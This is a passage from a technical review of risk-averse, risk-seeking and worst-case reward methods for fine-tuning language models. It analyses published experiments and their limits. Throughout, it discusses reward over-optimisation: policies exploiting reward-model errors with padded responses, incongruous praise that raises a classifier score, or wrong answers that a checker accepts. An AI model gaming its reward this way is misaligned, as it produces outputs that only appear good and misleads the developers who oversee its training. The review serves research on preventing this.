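Sun and colleagues tested PURM by reversing some of the training labels. Its uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, so a model trained mostly on reversed labels was confident in the wrong preferences. This is correct for a measure of noise in ratings, but such a measure doesn't reveal consistent errors. PURM was also less certain about mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than about ordinary chat, so its uncertainty does rise on some unfamiliar material.

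In RL, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model reached its best win rate around step 600 and then declined. With PURM and a penalty for uncertainty, the policy improved for longer and reached a higher peak. This peak was also higher than with the ensembles that Sun and colleagues tested. This is the best evidence here that a distributional reward model can delay over-optimisation.

The reason it worked is less clear, because the penalty measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, rather than using the standard deviation directly. Suppose the recent responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that their overlap is 1. A padded response with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.04. Even with a standard deviation of 3, its overlap is only 0.41. The penalty therefore treats the overrated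 outlier as more certain than the ordinary responses. Once most responses are padded, they overlap with one another and the penalty on them rises. The penalty may work partly by discouraging whatever the policy currently does most, which is useful but different from identifying where the reward model is unreliable.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It represents ambiguity in people's preferences with random features for each response, and the model's own uncertainty with random weights in the last layer. The distinction matters when using the pessimistic formulas of Hahami and colleagues. Given QRM's or DRM's distribution, the formulas would penalise a response that divides raters even if the reward model predicted their disagreement exactly, and would not penalise one that the model confidently overrates.

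## How has risk-sensitive reinforcement learning been used to fine-tune language models?

The simplest way to make a language model risk-averse is to sample a batch of its responses, rank them by score and update the model using only the lowest-scoring fraction α. This approximately maximises CVaR at level α, the average score of that fraction.

### Training on the worst of a batch

Suppose a batch has B responses with scores Rᵢ, and q is the score that marks off the lowest fraction α. A common estimate of the CVaR gradient multiplies the gradient of log π(yᵢ) by

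(Rᵢ − q)/(αB) when Rᵢ ≤ q, and by 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose B is 10, α is 0.4, and the four lowest scores are −3, −2, −1 and 0. Then q is 0, and the four weights are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. The other six responses get no weight, however good they are. The update makes the three responses with negative weights less likely, and the probability they lose goes to all other responses.

Training only on the worst responses can stall early on, because those responses may all be failures and the algorithm then discards the successes it could have learned from. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) therefore start from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and introduce the restriction gradually. In their experiment on film reviews, each batch has 128 prompts with one response each. The first 30 iterations use all 128 responses.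 The number then falls steadily, and from iteration 185 of 194 onward, the algorithm uses only the worst 52. The work appeared at NeurIPS in 2024 and used models that are now very old.

The tail in training therefore mixes hard prompts with responses that scored low by chance. The update is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, applied to the responses that remain. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction instead of q and then standardises the results, so the better responses in the tail can become more likely.

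GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the reward. The table gives average scores on the prompts that the classifiers rated worst before GPT-2 added any text. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
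| After supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| After ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| After risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The last two rows are averages over three training runs. The runs varied a lot on film reviews, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so that gap is less certain than the other two. A single run with the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave −1.51 for ordinary RLHF and −1.11 for the risk-averse version.

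The risk-averse models also scored higher on average over all prompts, at 4.58 against 4.29 on web text and 1.24 against 1.01 for GPT-J. Ordinary RLHF maximises average reward, so it should score higher on that measure if both methods have finished training and stay equally close to the reference policy. The risk-averse models may have moved further from that policy. Both methods adjusted β towards the same KL target, but the risk-averse one measured the divergence only on the responses it kept. The risk-averse model's perplexity, which measures how unlikely it finds a fixed set of positive reviews, was 47.4 against 44.3. Lowering α from 40 to 20 per cent raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. A smaller KL penalty in ordinary RLHF might have produced the same pattern, so some of the gain may not come from risk aversion.

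### One model for several risk levels

Medical advice probably calls for a smaller α than creative writing, but this method needs a new training run for each value. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input. Writing α into the prompt gave weak control. Adding five small sets of attention parameters and a network that mixes them according to α worked better, and made a 70-million-parameter model about 1 per cent larger.

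A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and risk level, so the algorithm doesn't need to rank anything. Each sampled response above the threshold raises it by one unit, and each response below lowers it by 1/α − 1 units. At α = 0.2, one response below cancels four above, so the threshold settles where a fifth of the responses fall below it. The policy then maximises the usual threshold formula for CVaR, applied to each response's learned reward minus its KL penalty.

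The newer method defines the tail as the worst responses to each prompt and averages its objective over prompts. Suppose one prompt's responses always score −5, while another's score 10 four times in five and 0 otherwise. In a batch with equal numbers of responses to each, the worst fifth all come from the first prompt. Ranking each prompt's responses separately also puts the second prompt's zeros in the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues' method therefore concentrates more on hard prompts, while the newer one targets the worst responses to every prompt.

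Liu and colleagues trained the model at risk levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent and tested it at levels in between. One task, scored by a separate cost model, was to avoid harmful responses in 19 categories. Another was the film-review task, again using the sentiment classifier. The table shows each model's CVaR at risk levels of 20 and 80 per cent.

| Training | Safety, 20% | Safety, 80% | Reviews, 20% | Reviews, 80% |
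|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α of 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed α of 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| A separate model for the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches a separate model for each level. But on the safety task, the model with a fixed α of 10 per cent comes within about 0.1 of the best at both levels, so developers could use that one instead. The film reviews show a tradeoff, but the standard deviations across five runs are about 0.2 to 0.26, larger than the differences at 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose α for a real application.

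### Hard questions and verifiable rewards

When a checker gives each answer 1 or 0, the CVaR of the reward on a single question is a poor objective. CVaR at 20 per cent is the average reward of the worst fifth of answers, so it is 0 unless the model succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. Questions that the model usually fails would therefore give no learning signal. GRPO has a milder version of this problem. If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, each reward equals the group average, and the update from that question is zero.

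*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grouping questions. Each bundle contains one answer to each of five questions, and its score is the number of right answers, from 0 to 5. The objective gives extra weight to the lowest fifth of bundle scores, ordinary weight to the middle three fifths and none to the top fifth. If the thresholds between these groups are scores of 1 and 4, and the lowest fifth counts double, the advantages for scores from 0 to 5 are −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. The first right answer therefore raises the advantage by 2, the next three raise it by 1 each, and the fifth does not change it. All five answers in a bundle share its advantage.

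A question that the model always fails now produces an update, but bundling adds no information about how to solve it. The algorithm assigns answers to bundles at random, so whether a wrong answer ends up in a good bundle depends on which answers to the other four questions it happens to be grouped with. With advantages like those above, the update on average makes all the sampled wrong answers less likely. That may lead the model to produce different answers, but it doesn't favour any particular alternative.

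A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7 per cent on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9 for DAPO, the next-best method, and 40.4 for GRPO. RiskPO's largest lead over DAPO was on AIME 2024, where it scored 33.3 per cent to DAPO's 26.6, a difference of only two problems. On two easier sets, RiskPO averaged 68.3 per cent, DAPO 67.8 and GRPO 66.6.

RiskPO's lead over GRPO depended on bundling. With one question per bundle, it scored 65.8 on the easier sets, slightly below GRPO. This is probably because a yes-or-no score has only two values, which gives a risk measure little variation to use. Moving the lower threshold from 20 to 10 per cent also lowered the score by about 1.4 points, most of the lead over GRPO, so either the method is sensitive to its settings or the results are noisy. During training, the two methods had almost the same mean reward, but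 RiskPO did better on the lowest-scoring bundles and kept its answers more varied.

### Aiming for the best of several samples

Sometimes one success in many attempts is enough, for example when a program can check every answer. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, therefore use a risk-seeking objective, which for each question is

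β log E[exp(r/β)].

This mirrors the entropic risk, but as β shrinks it approaches the highest possible reward instead of the lowest. (Jiang and colleagues use the inverse of β.) The resulting advantage of an answer is

β · (exp(r/β) / (average of exp(r/β)) − 1).

If only one of 16 answers to a question is right, that answer has an advantage of 2.14 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.94 when training maximises the mean reward. If 15 of the 16 are right, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −0.43 instead of −0.94. Measured by total absolute advantage across the 16 answers, the hard question gets five times as much weight as the easy one at β = 0.5, whereas maximising the mean weights them equally.

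The motivation is that ordinary training can get stuck on a decent but common answer. A policy-gradient step raises each answer's score in proportion to its current probability. The best answer, if it is rare, may therefore gain less than a common one that is only above average, and so lose probability. In a toy problem with 100 actions, Jiang and colleagues started the policy near an action with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training stayed there, but training with a β of 0.25 or less found the best action, which had a reward of 1.

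They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, risk-seeking training raised the average chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right from 45.3 per cent with GRPO to 48.3 per cent, and raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, success within 32 attempts rose from 37.5 to 42.0 per cent, while single-attempt accuracy was unchanged. Another method, designed for multiple attempts, reached 51.0 per cent within 32 attempts with the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 26.2 per cent on a single attempt. Risk-seeking training also made the model less reliable on some problems that it had always solved with GRPO.

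Ren and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but the two papers apply risk measures to different things. When Ren and colleagues reversed their objective to favour the highest-scoring bundles, accuracy on one set of problems stalled at 54 per cent, against 56 for the risk-averse version. Seeking risk among the answers to one question gives more weight to questions where success is rare, and avoiding risk among bundles gives more weight to bundles where most answers are wrong. Both therefore shift training towards hard questions, while Ren and colleagues' reversed objective shifts it towards easy ones. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats CVaR and the risk-seeking objective as special cases of a single algorithm, which makes them easier to compare on equal terms.

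### Risk at every token

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies risk measures one token at a time. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. At each position in a response, it compares the probabilities that the reference and trained models give to every possible next token. It takes the CVaR or entropic risk of the log ratio of these probabilities, whereas an earlier token-level method takes the average.

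The tail here consists of possible next tokens, which nobody scores for quality. The method limits drift from the reference model, so it is closer to a modified KL penalty than to a safeguard against bad responses. In tests on dialogue data with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, it usually predicted human preferences at least as well as the earlier method while drifting less.

Learning from human feedback would be much harder in theory with a step-by-step CVaR of the reward. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) gives a regret bound with a factor of √(α^−(H+1)) for runs of H steps. With α at 10 per cent and ten tokens, this factor is about 316,000. The paper also proves, for a related setting without human feedback, that such exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

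### Bad responses with good scores

Apart from the token-level method, all these methods rely on a reward model or checker to decide what is in the tail.

| Method | What it ranks or weights | Who scored it in training | Who scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse RLHF | One response to each prompt in a batch | Sentiment or toxicity classifier | The same classifier |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Several responses to one prompt | Classifier or cost model | The same model, plus a language-model judge |
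| RiskPO | Bundles of five questions | Answer checker | Answer checker, on test problems |
| Risk-seeking GRPO | Several answers to one question | Answer checker | Answer checker, on test problems |

Risk-averse training does not target bad responses that wrongly get high scores, because they never enter the lower tail. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 80 ordinary ones have a reward of 3, ten toxic ones have a reward of −10, and ten padded ones have a learned reward of 5 but a true reward of −20. The worst 10 per cent by learned reward are all toxic. If training on them eliminates toxic responses and the rest keep their proportions, the share of padded responses rises from 10 to about 11 per cent.

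But the true average also rises, from −0.6 to 0.4, because the toxic responses really were bad. The best argument for risk-averse fine-tuning is that, even with a perfect reward, a user who receives a toxic response isn't helped by the other 99 responses being polite.

Risk aversion might also slow over-optimisation. Ordinary RL would give each padded response in this batch an advantage of 3.1, while CVaR training neither directly encourages nor discourages these responses.

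The opposite error, a good response with a wrongly low score, does enter the tail, and CVaR magnifies it. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse an agent that learns its reward from K comparisons, of which an adversary has reversed up to C. If all the errors are in the worst tenth of responses and they lower the mean by 0.05, they lower CVaR at 10 per cent by 0.5. Ni and Lai's regret bound is roughly proportional to

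√(K/α) + C/α,

leaving out factors that depend on the reward model. Moving from the mean to CVaR at 10 per cent multiplies the first term, for ordinary sampling error, by about 3.2 and the second, for reversed comparisons, by 10.

The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood behaviour. This lowered regret in simulations with four kinds of attack. However, the algorithm assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it wasn't tested on language models.

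Chaudhary and colleagues' results are the most exposed to the objection, because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement. In one example, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier's score rises from −2.99 to 0.69, although the review makes little sense. Chaudhary and colleagues checked whether the model was just repeating positive words, and found that its responses were about as varied as before. That rules out simple repetition, but the model could still be raising its score by adding praise that doesn't fit the rest of the review.

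Liu and colleagues offer better evidence that the improvement is real. A separate language model, Gemma 4, judged the safety of responses from the 70-million-parameter models, and the untrained model won none of its comparisons with the risk-conditioned one on the main safety task. But the judge did not compare the risk-conditioned model with one trained on the mean reward, so the result is stronger evidence for training against harmful responses than for risk aversion. The judge also scored only safety, so an evasive or meaningless answer could win.

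The mathematics results are more trustworthy because the test problems have known answers. These results support focusing more on failures when the scores are mostly right. Gao and colleagues tracked an independent gold reward through training, but none of these language-model experiments did, so there is no direct evidence that risk aversion delays over-optimisation.

Risk-seeking objectives are probably more dangerous when the scorer can be exploited, because an exploit often first appears as a rare response with an unusually high score, and these objectives amplify such responses. In the example with one success in 16, if that success had been a wrong answer the checker accepted, risk-seeking training would have more than doubled that answer's advantage. Jiang and colleagues note that success in several attempts approximates the quality of the best attempt only if the reward model is reliable.

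## How have worst-case rewards been used to fine-tune language models?

In the simplest worst-case method, developers score each response with several reward models and train on the lowest score, so a response earns a high reward only if every reward model rates it highly.

### Combining several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with two others, the mean of the scores and the mean minus λ times their variance. The table applies all three rules, with λ = 0.5, to hypothetical scores from five reward models for three responses.

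| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The mean ranks both disputed responses above the steady one, so a single inflated score can be enough for a response to win. The minimum ignores the stray 9 but uses the stray 1 as the response's score. That low score is appropriate if the other four models overrated the response, but not if the fifth model is faulty. The variance rule can't distinguish between the two disputed responses.

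Each rule scores responses individually, so the lowest score can come from a different reward model for each response. As in the restaurant host example, this is more cautious than using the single reward model that scores the whole policy lowest.

The experiment repeated OpenAI's gold-reward study with open models, which are now old. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and most of the reward models had 44 million. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. The five reward models in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

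With best-of-n sampling, the minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which did lower it noticeably. Ensembles therefore seem to work best with a small KL penalty. Larger reward models and more data also helped, and the ensembles added to those gains.

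### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the entropic risk of a response's possible rewards,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The first two rules are its limits: the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero.

The variance rule comes from assuming that the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(−r/β) is then exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

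μ − σ²/2β,

so λ equals 1/2β. For other distributions this is only the start of a series, whose next term is κ₃/6β². Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. For the scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, the variance rule is accurate at β = 10, where it gives 4.80 and the exact formula 4.78. At β = 0.1 it gives −15, while the exact formula gives 1.16.

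The derivation also suggests a value for λ if β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, but this is of limited help. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling, which corresponds to β = 1. But their PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. A response whose scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 would then lose 2 points. Developers can set the two coefficients separately, as Hahami and colleagues allow, but then they have to tune λ again. The paper explains what the rules assume but reports no experiments to show which one works best.

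Small ensembles also estimate the penalty poorly. With five reward models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71 per cent, so a penalty that should be 2 points is often off by about 1.4. The exact formula depends heavily on rare low scores, which a small sample often misses. If one in ten plausible reward models would give a bad response a low score, a random sample of five would include no such model 59 per cent of the time. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles.

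### A KL penalty that grows with disagreement

Instead of lowering the reward of an uncertain response, developers can make it more expensive for the policy to move towards that response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL term for each response by σ², the variance of its reward. Their version of PPO maximises the average of

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

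Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. The first has a learned reward of 5 with a variance of 100, and the second has a learned reward of 3 with a variance of 1. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the first response 88 per cent of the time under an ordinary KL penalty, but only 19 per cent of the time under the weighted penalty. As the variance of a response grows, its probability approaches 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its probability under the reference policy, almost regardless of its learned reward.

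(The paper gives the best policy as proportional to π_ref · exp(r/βσ²), which would change if someone added a constant to every reward. The exact solution is π_ref · exp((r − c)/βσ² − 1), where c makes the probabilities sum to one, and it doesn't have this problem.)

The theory behind the method bounds the gain of the whole policy over the reference policy. This bound is useless for language because it needs a safety margin that grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and responses. The training objective applies the caution to each response separately.

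Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method, the new one and ordinary PPO, for seven combinations of language model and reward. In one combination, GPT-2 learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, and a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 with PPO, a statistically indistinguishable difference. But the variance across runs fell from 0.076 with PPO to 0.012 with the new method, and the share of runs that ended up worse than the reference policy fell from 29 to 5 per cent. This share also fell in the other six combinations, with the smallest drop from 29 to 24 per cent and the largest from 36 to 7 per cent.

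Those six provide little evidence about over-optimisation. A prompted language model gave an interval of scores for each response, the training reward was a random draw from that interval, and the true reward was its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero for every response, so none was consistently overrated.

The comparison also favours the new method because its penalty can be much stronger. A response with an interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so its penalty is 33 times as strong as in the ordinary runs. A stronger penalty keeps policies closer to their shared starting point, so they tend to differ less from one another. Giving ordinary PPO the same average penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing which responses are uncertain.

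### Blending the worst case with the best guess

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applied Xu and Mannor's weighted objective to language models. The objective weights the nominal reward by λ and the worst case by 1 − λ, so λ = 1 is ordinary RLHF.

Yan and colleagues adapt Llama-3-8B into a reward model with five output heads on a shared network. Each head learns from a different fifth of the data and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward, and all five together form the uncertainty set. Yan and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then train each head to match that model's predicted preference probabilities rather than the raters' choices, so a mistake in the first model can pass to all five heads.

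As written, the objective uses the one head that scores the policy lowest overall. The paper's discussion of its experiments instead describes taking the lowest score for each response, which is more cautious.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six values of λ and tested it on 16 benchmarks, on subjects such as science, common sense and school mathematics. After 200 steps of PPO, accuracy was on average 0.99 per cent higher with λ = 0.4 than with ordinary RLHF, and 1.40 per cent higher with λ = 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42 and 2.03 per cent.

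These appear to be relative increases. The individual scores at 800 steps give average gains of about 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points, excluding one benchmark that doesn't report accuracy. Nearly a third of the gain at λ = 0.4 comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 33.2 per cent of them before RL, 31.5 per cent after ordinary RLHF and 36.2 per cent after training with λ = 0.4.

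On the same scores, the pure worst case (λ = 0) gained about 1.0 point. The results therefore support using the lowest reward score more than they support blending it with a best guess. The evaluation scores also measure the model's knowledge and reasoning, not the quality of the responses that the reward model scored. Without a gold reward, they can show that cautious training did less damage to those abilities, but not directly that it reduced over-optimisation.

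Yan and colleagues also asked whether it is worse for a reward to be too high or too low. They trained one policy on the highest of the five scores and another on the lowest. The lowest score gave better results on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and the highest on three, with one tie. On some tasks, training on the highest score made faster progress at first, but performance later declined. Training on the mean gave results in between, and performance also declined after 800 steps.

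They suggest that this is because most prompts have many good answers. If the reward for a good answer is too low, the policy can learn another, but if the reward for a bad answer is too high, the policy will learn that one. This is plausible, but lowering every score by the same amount would change nothing, so the minimum must tend to lower the scores of worse responses more than those of better ones.

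A further experiment replaced all the scores with random numbers. After 200 steps, performance fell most when the reward was a single random number, less when it was the lowest of several, and least when it was constant. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution varies about a third less than a single draw, so it disturbs the policy less. But the highest of five varies just as much as the lowest, so reduced variation can't explain why the minimum did better than the maximum.

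### Minimising the largest regret

Wang and colleagues minimize the policy's worst-case regret instead of maximizing its worst-case value. For each prompt, an adversary may change the learned scores of the possible responses by a total of at most δ. The worst case therefore depends on the policy's whole distribution of responses to a prompt, but the adversary can choose a different error for each prompt.

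The adversary does best by spending its whole budget on raising the score of one response, k. This adds δ to what a policy that always gave response k would earn. It adds only δ · π(k) to what the trained policy earns, because that policy gives response k with probability π(k). The largest regret is therefore

the maximum over k of r(k) + δ(1 − π(k)), minus the policy's expected learned reward.

The most threatening response is the one with the highest r(k) − δ · π(k), which Wang and colleagues call its uncovered reward. The policy can reduce a response's uncovered reward by giving it more probability, but this lowers the expected learned reward unless the response has the highest learned reward. The solution, which they call water-filling, is to bring the highest uncovered rewards down to a common level, as long as the protection is worth the lost reward, and to give the remaining probability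 to the response with the highest learned reward.

The table shows the result for responses A, B and C with learned scores of 8, 5 and 4, along with the policy that maximises the worst-case value.

| Budget δ | A | B | C | Policy with the best worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always A |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | A and B equally |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | All three equally |
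| 12 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | All three equally |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | All three equally |

At δ = 4, the uncovered rewards of A and B are both 4.5 and that of C is 4, so the policy gives C no probability. At δ = 6, the uncovered rewards of B and C are both 4. To lower both by 6 hundredths of a point, the policy would have to move 1 per cent of its probability from A to B and another 1 per cent from A to C, which would lower the learned reward by 7 hundredths. The policy therefore gives C no probability until δ reaches 7.

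A language model can't list all its possible responses, so the training algorithm turns the hedge into a bonus. In the simplest version, it adds δ to the learned reward of the sampled response with the highest uncovered reward and otherwise runs GRPO as usual. A softer version divides the bonus among all G responses sampled for the prompt. The bonus for response k is

δG · e(k) / Σⱼ (e(j)/p(j)), with e(k) = exp((r(k) − δ · p(k))/τ),

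where p(k) is the response's share of the total probability of the sampled responses, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the bonus spreads.

For example, two sampled responses might have scores of 1 and 0.9, with δ = 5 and τ = 2. If they are equally probable, both bonuses are about 2.5 and the first response keeps the higher total. If the first has 90 per cent of the probability, the bonuses are 0.14 and 0.98, so the second has the higher total, 1.88 against 1.14. The method thus encourages high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. Instead of using a KL penalty, it increases the budget δ in proportion to the KL divergence from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference.

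Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the benchmark described earlier, in which a 0.5-billion-parameter language model trained against one reward model and another scored the results. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured relative to its starting value and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
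|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that maximising the worst-case value is too pessimistic, but the other columns don't fit that explanation well. An overly pessimistic policy should gain little learned reward. The worst-case policy gained as much learned reward as the best regret policy and moved about as far from its starting point, but it gained much less gold reward. Its budget was also fixed, so the gap of 0.64 combines the effect of using regret with the effect of letting the budget grow.

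The direct version of the regret bonus did slightly worse than GRPO, so the whole advantage over GRPO depends on the softer version. By that version's formula, if one sampled response is a billion times less likely than the others, its term dominates the sum in the denominator and every bonus in the group shrinks to almost zero. Differences this large are common among long texts, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the bonus.

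The comparison with ensembles isn't quite fair either. The five ensemble members were built on small language encoders, while the other methods used a stronger reward model. All the methods ran without a KL penalty, though Coste and colleagues found that ensembles needed a small one to prevent over-optimisation with PPO.

The biggest limitation is the judge, which was another reward model rather than a person. It had labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the training reward model. Wang and colleagues also used it to choose their method's settings, trying 20 combinations for the version that won. Developers whose reward model is wrong don't have a better one to tune against, and if they did, they could train on it directly. The method also doesn't end over-optimisation, since the reported figures are peaks and the gold reward can still fall afterwards.

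Two further experiments varied the quality of the training reward model, which had originally agreed with the judge on 85.7 per cent of pairs. Over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more with a model that agreed on 73.6 per cent. At 95.2 per cent, the methods performed about equally well, so improving the reward model removed most of the need for a robust objective in this benchmark.

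### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Although DPO fits no separate reward model, the policy it trains still implies a reward for each response. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, suppose that the implied reward of response y may be off by up to κ(y). The worst case for each response is then its reward minus κ(y), whatever the policy does. By the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty, the robust policy is

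the ordinary DPO policy × exp(−κ(y)/β),

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Developers can therefore make an existing model more cautious without retraining it, provided that they know κ.

The size of κ depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses. If raters have compared A with B a hundred times and B with C once, κ is 0.67 times a common factor for C and 0.34 times that factor for A. When the factor is 1 and β is 0.1, the adjustment divides the odds of C against A by about 26. The value for A is well above zero even after a hundred comparisons, because the formula measures each reward from the average of all three, and C's reward is poorly known.

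In a small grid world where raters had compared some actions much less often than others, the robust policy earned 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke 73 per cent fewer safety constraints. Language is harder because the theorem requires a chain of comparisons linking all the responses to a prompt, and a typical dataset contains two responses per prompt and nothing about the rest.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty differently in their language-model test, basing it on how strongly the model preferred one response to the other. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the adjustment widened the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses from 21.97 to 23.05, but accuracy stayed at 58 per cent. They didn't evaluate any newly written responses, so the test gives no evidence about over-optimisation.

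*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) takes its worst case over the whole policy. The adversary chooses one reward function r for all prompts and responses, and tries to minimise

η · (the policy's average reward − a baseline policy's average reward − β · KL) + the loss of r on the comparisons.

The loss measures how badly r fits the raters' choices, and η sets the weight the adversary puts on lowering the policy's reward. The objective subtracts the baseline's reward, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores cancels out.

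This adversary can lower scores that the data barely constrain. Reducing a response's lead over its rival from 3 points to 0 raises the loss by 0.64 if raters have preferred it to that rival once, and by 644 if they have done so a thousand times. If they have never compared the response with anything, the same change may not raise the loss.

Searching for the worst reward function during training would be expensive, but a short calculation avoids it. Suppose the adversary can move first without changing the result. The policy then replies with the best policy for r, and rearranging its closed form gives

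r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z.

For this policy, the average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. The baseline's average reward is β log Z plus β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the baseline's responses. Subtracting the second quantity from the first cancels Z and leaves, apart from a constant, −β times the average log-probability that the new policy gives to the baseline's responses. This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those responses. Writing the loss on the comparisons in terms of the policy gives the DPO loss.

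Developers can therefore get this form of pessimism by adding a multiple of the SFT loss to DPO, without computing a worst-case reward. The added term keeps the policy likely to write responses like the baseline's, which discourages it from drifting towards text that nobody has compared. It gives much less protection when the comparisons are misleading. If raters consistently preferred padded responses, a reward that scored padding low would fit their choices badly, so the worst-case reward would tend to keep that score high.

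## Do estimates of reward uncertainty contain the true reward?

Estimates of reward uncertainty often don't contain the true reward. They can show where a reward model lacked data, and using them has reduced over-optimisation in experiments. But they tend to miss errors that all the plausible reward models share, and researchers usually test them on responses unlike the ones a policy produces after training.

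### How developers estimate the uncertainty

The most common way to estimate reward uncertainty is to measure how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. This disagreement shows which scores depend on accidents of training, such as the order of the data. A mistake in the data, or in the language model that all ten started from, may not cause any disagreement.

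Dropout can replace an ensemble of reward models and takes less compute. One network scores a response many times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. Scores that depend on only a few units vary more, but every score comes from the same trained weights.

A Bayesian last layer also uses one network. The network turns each response into a list of numbers z, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method treats the weights as uncertain, which gives the reward a standard deviation of

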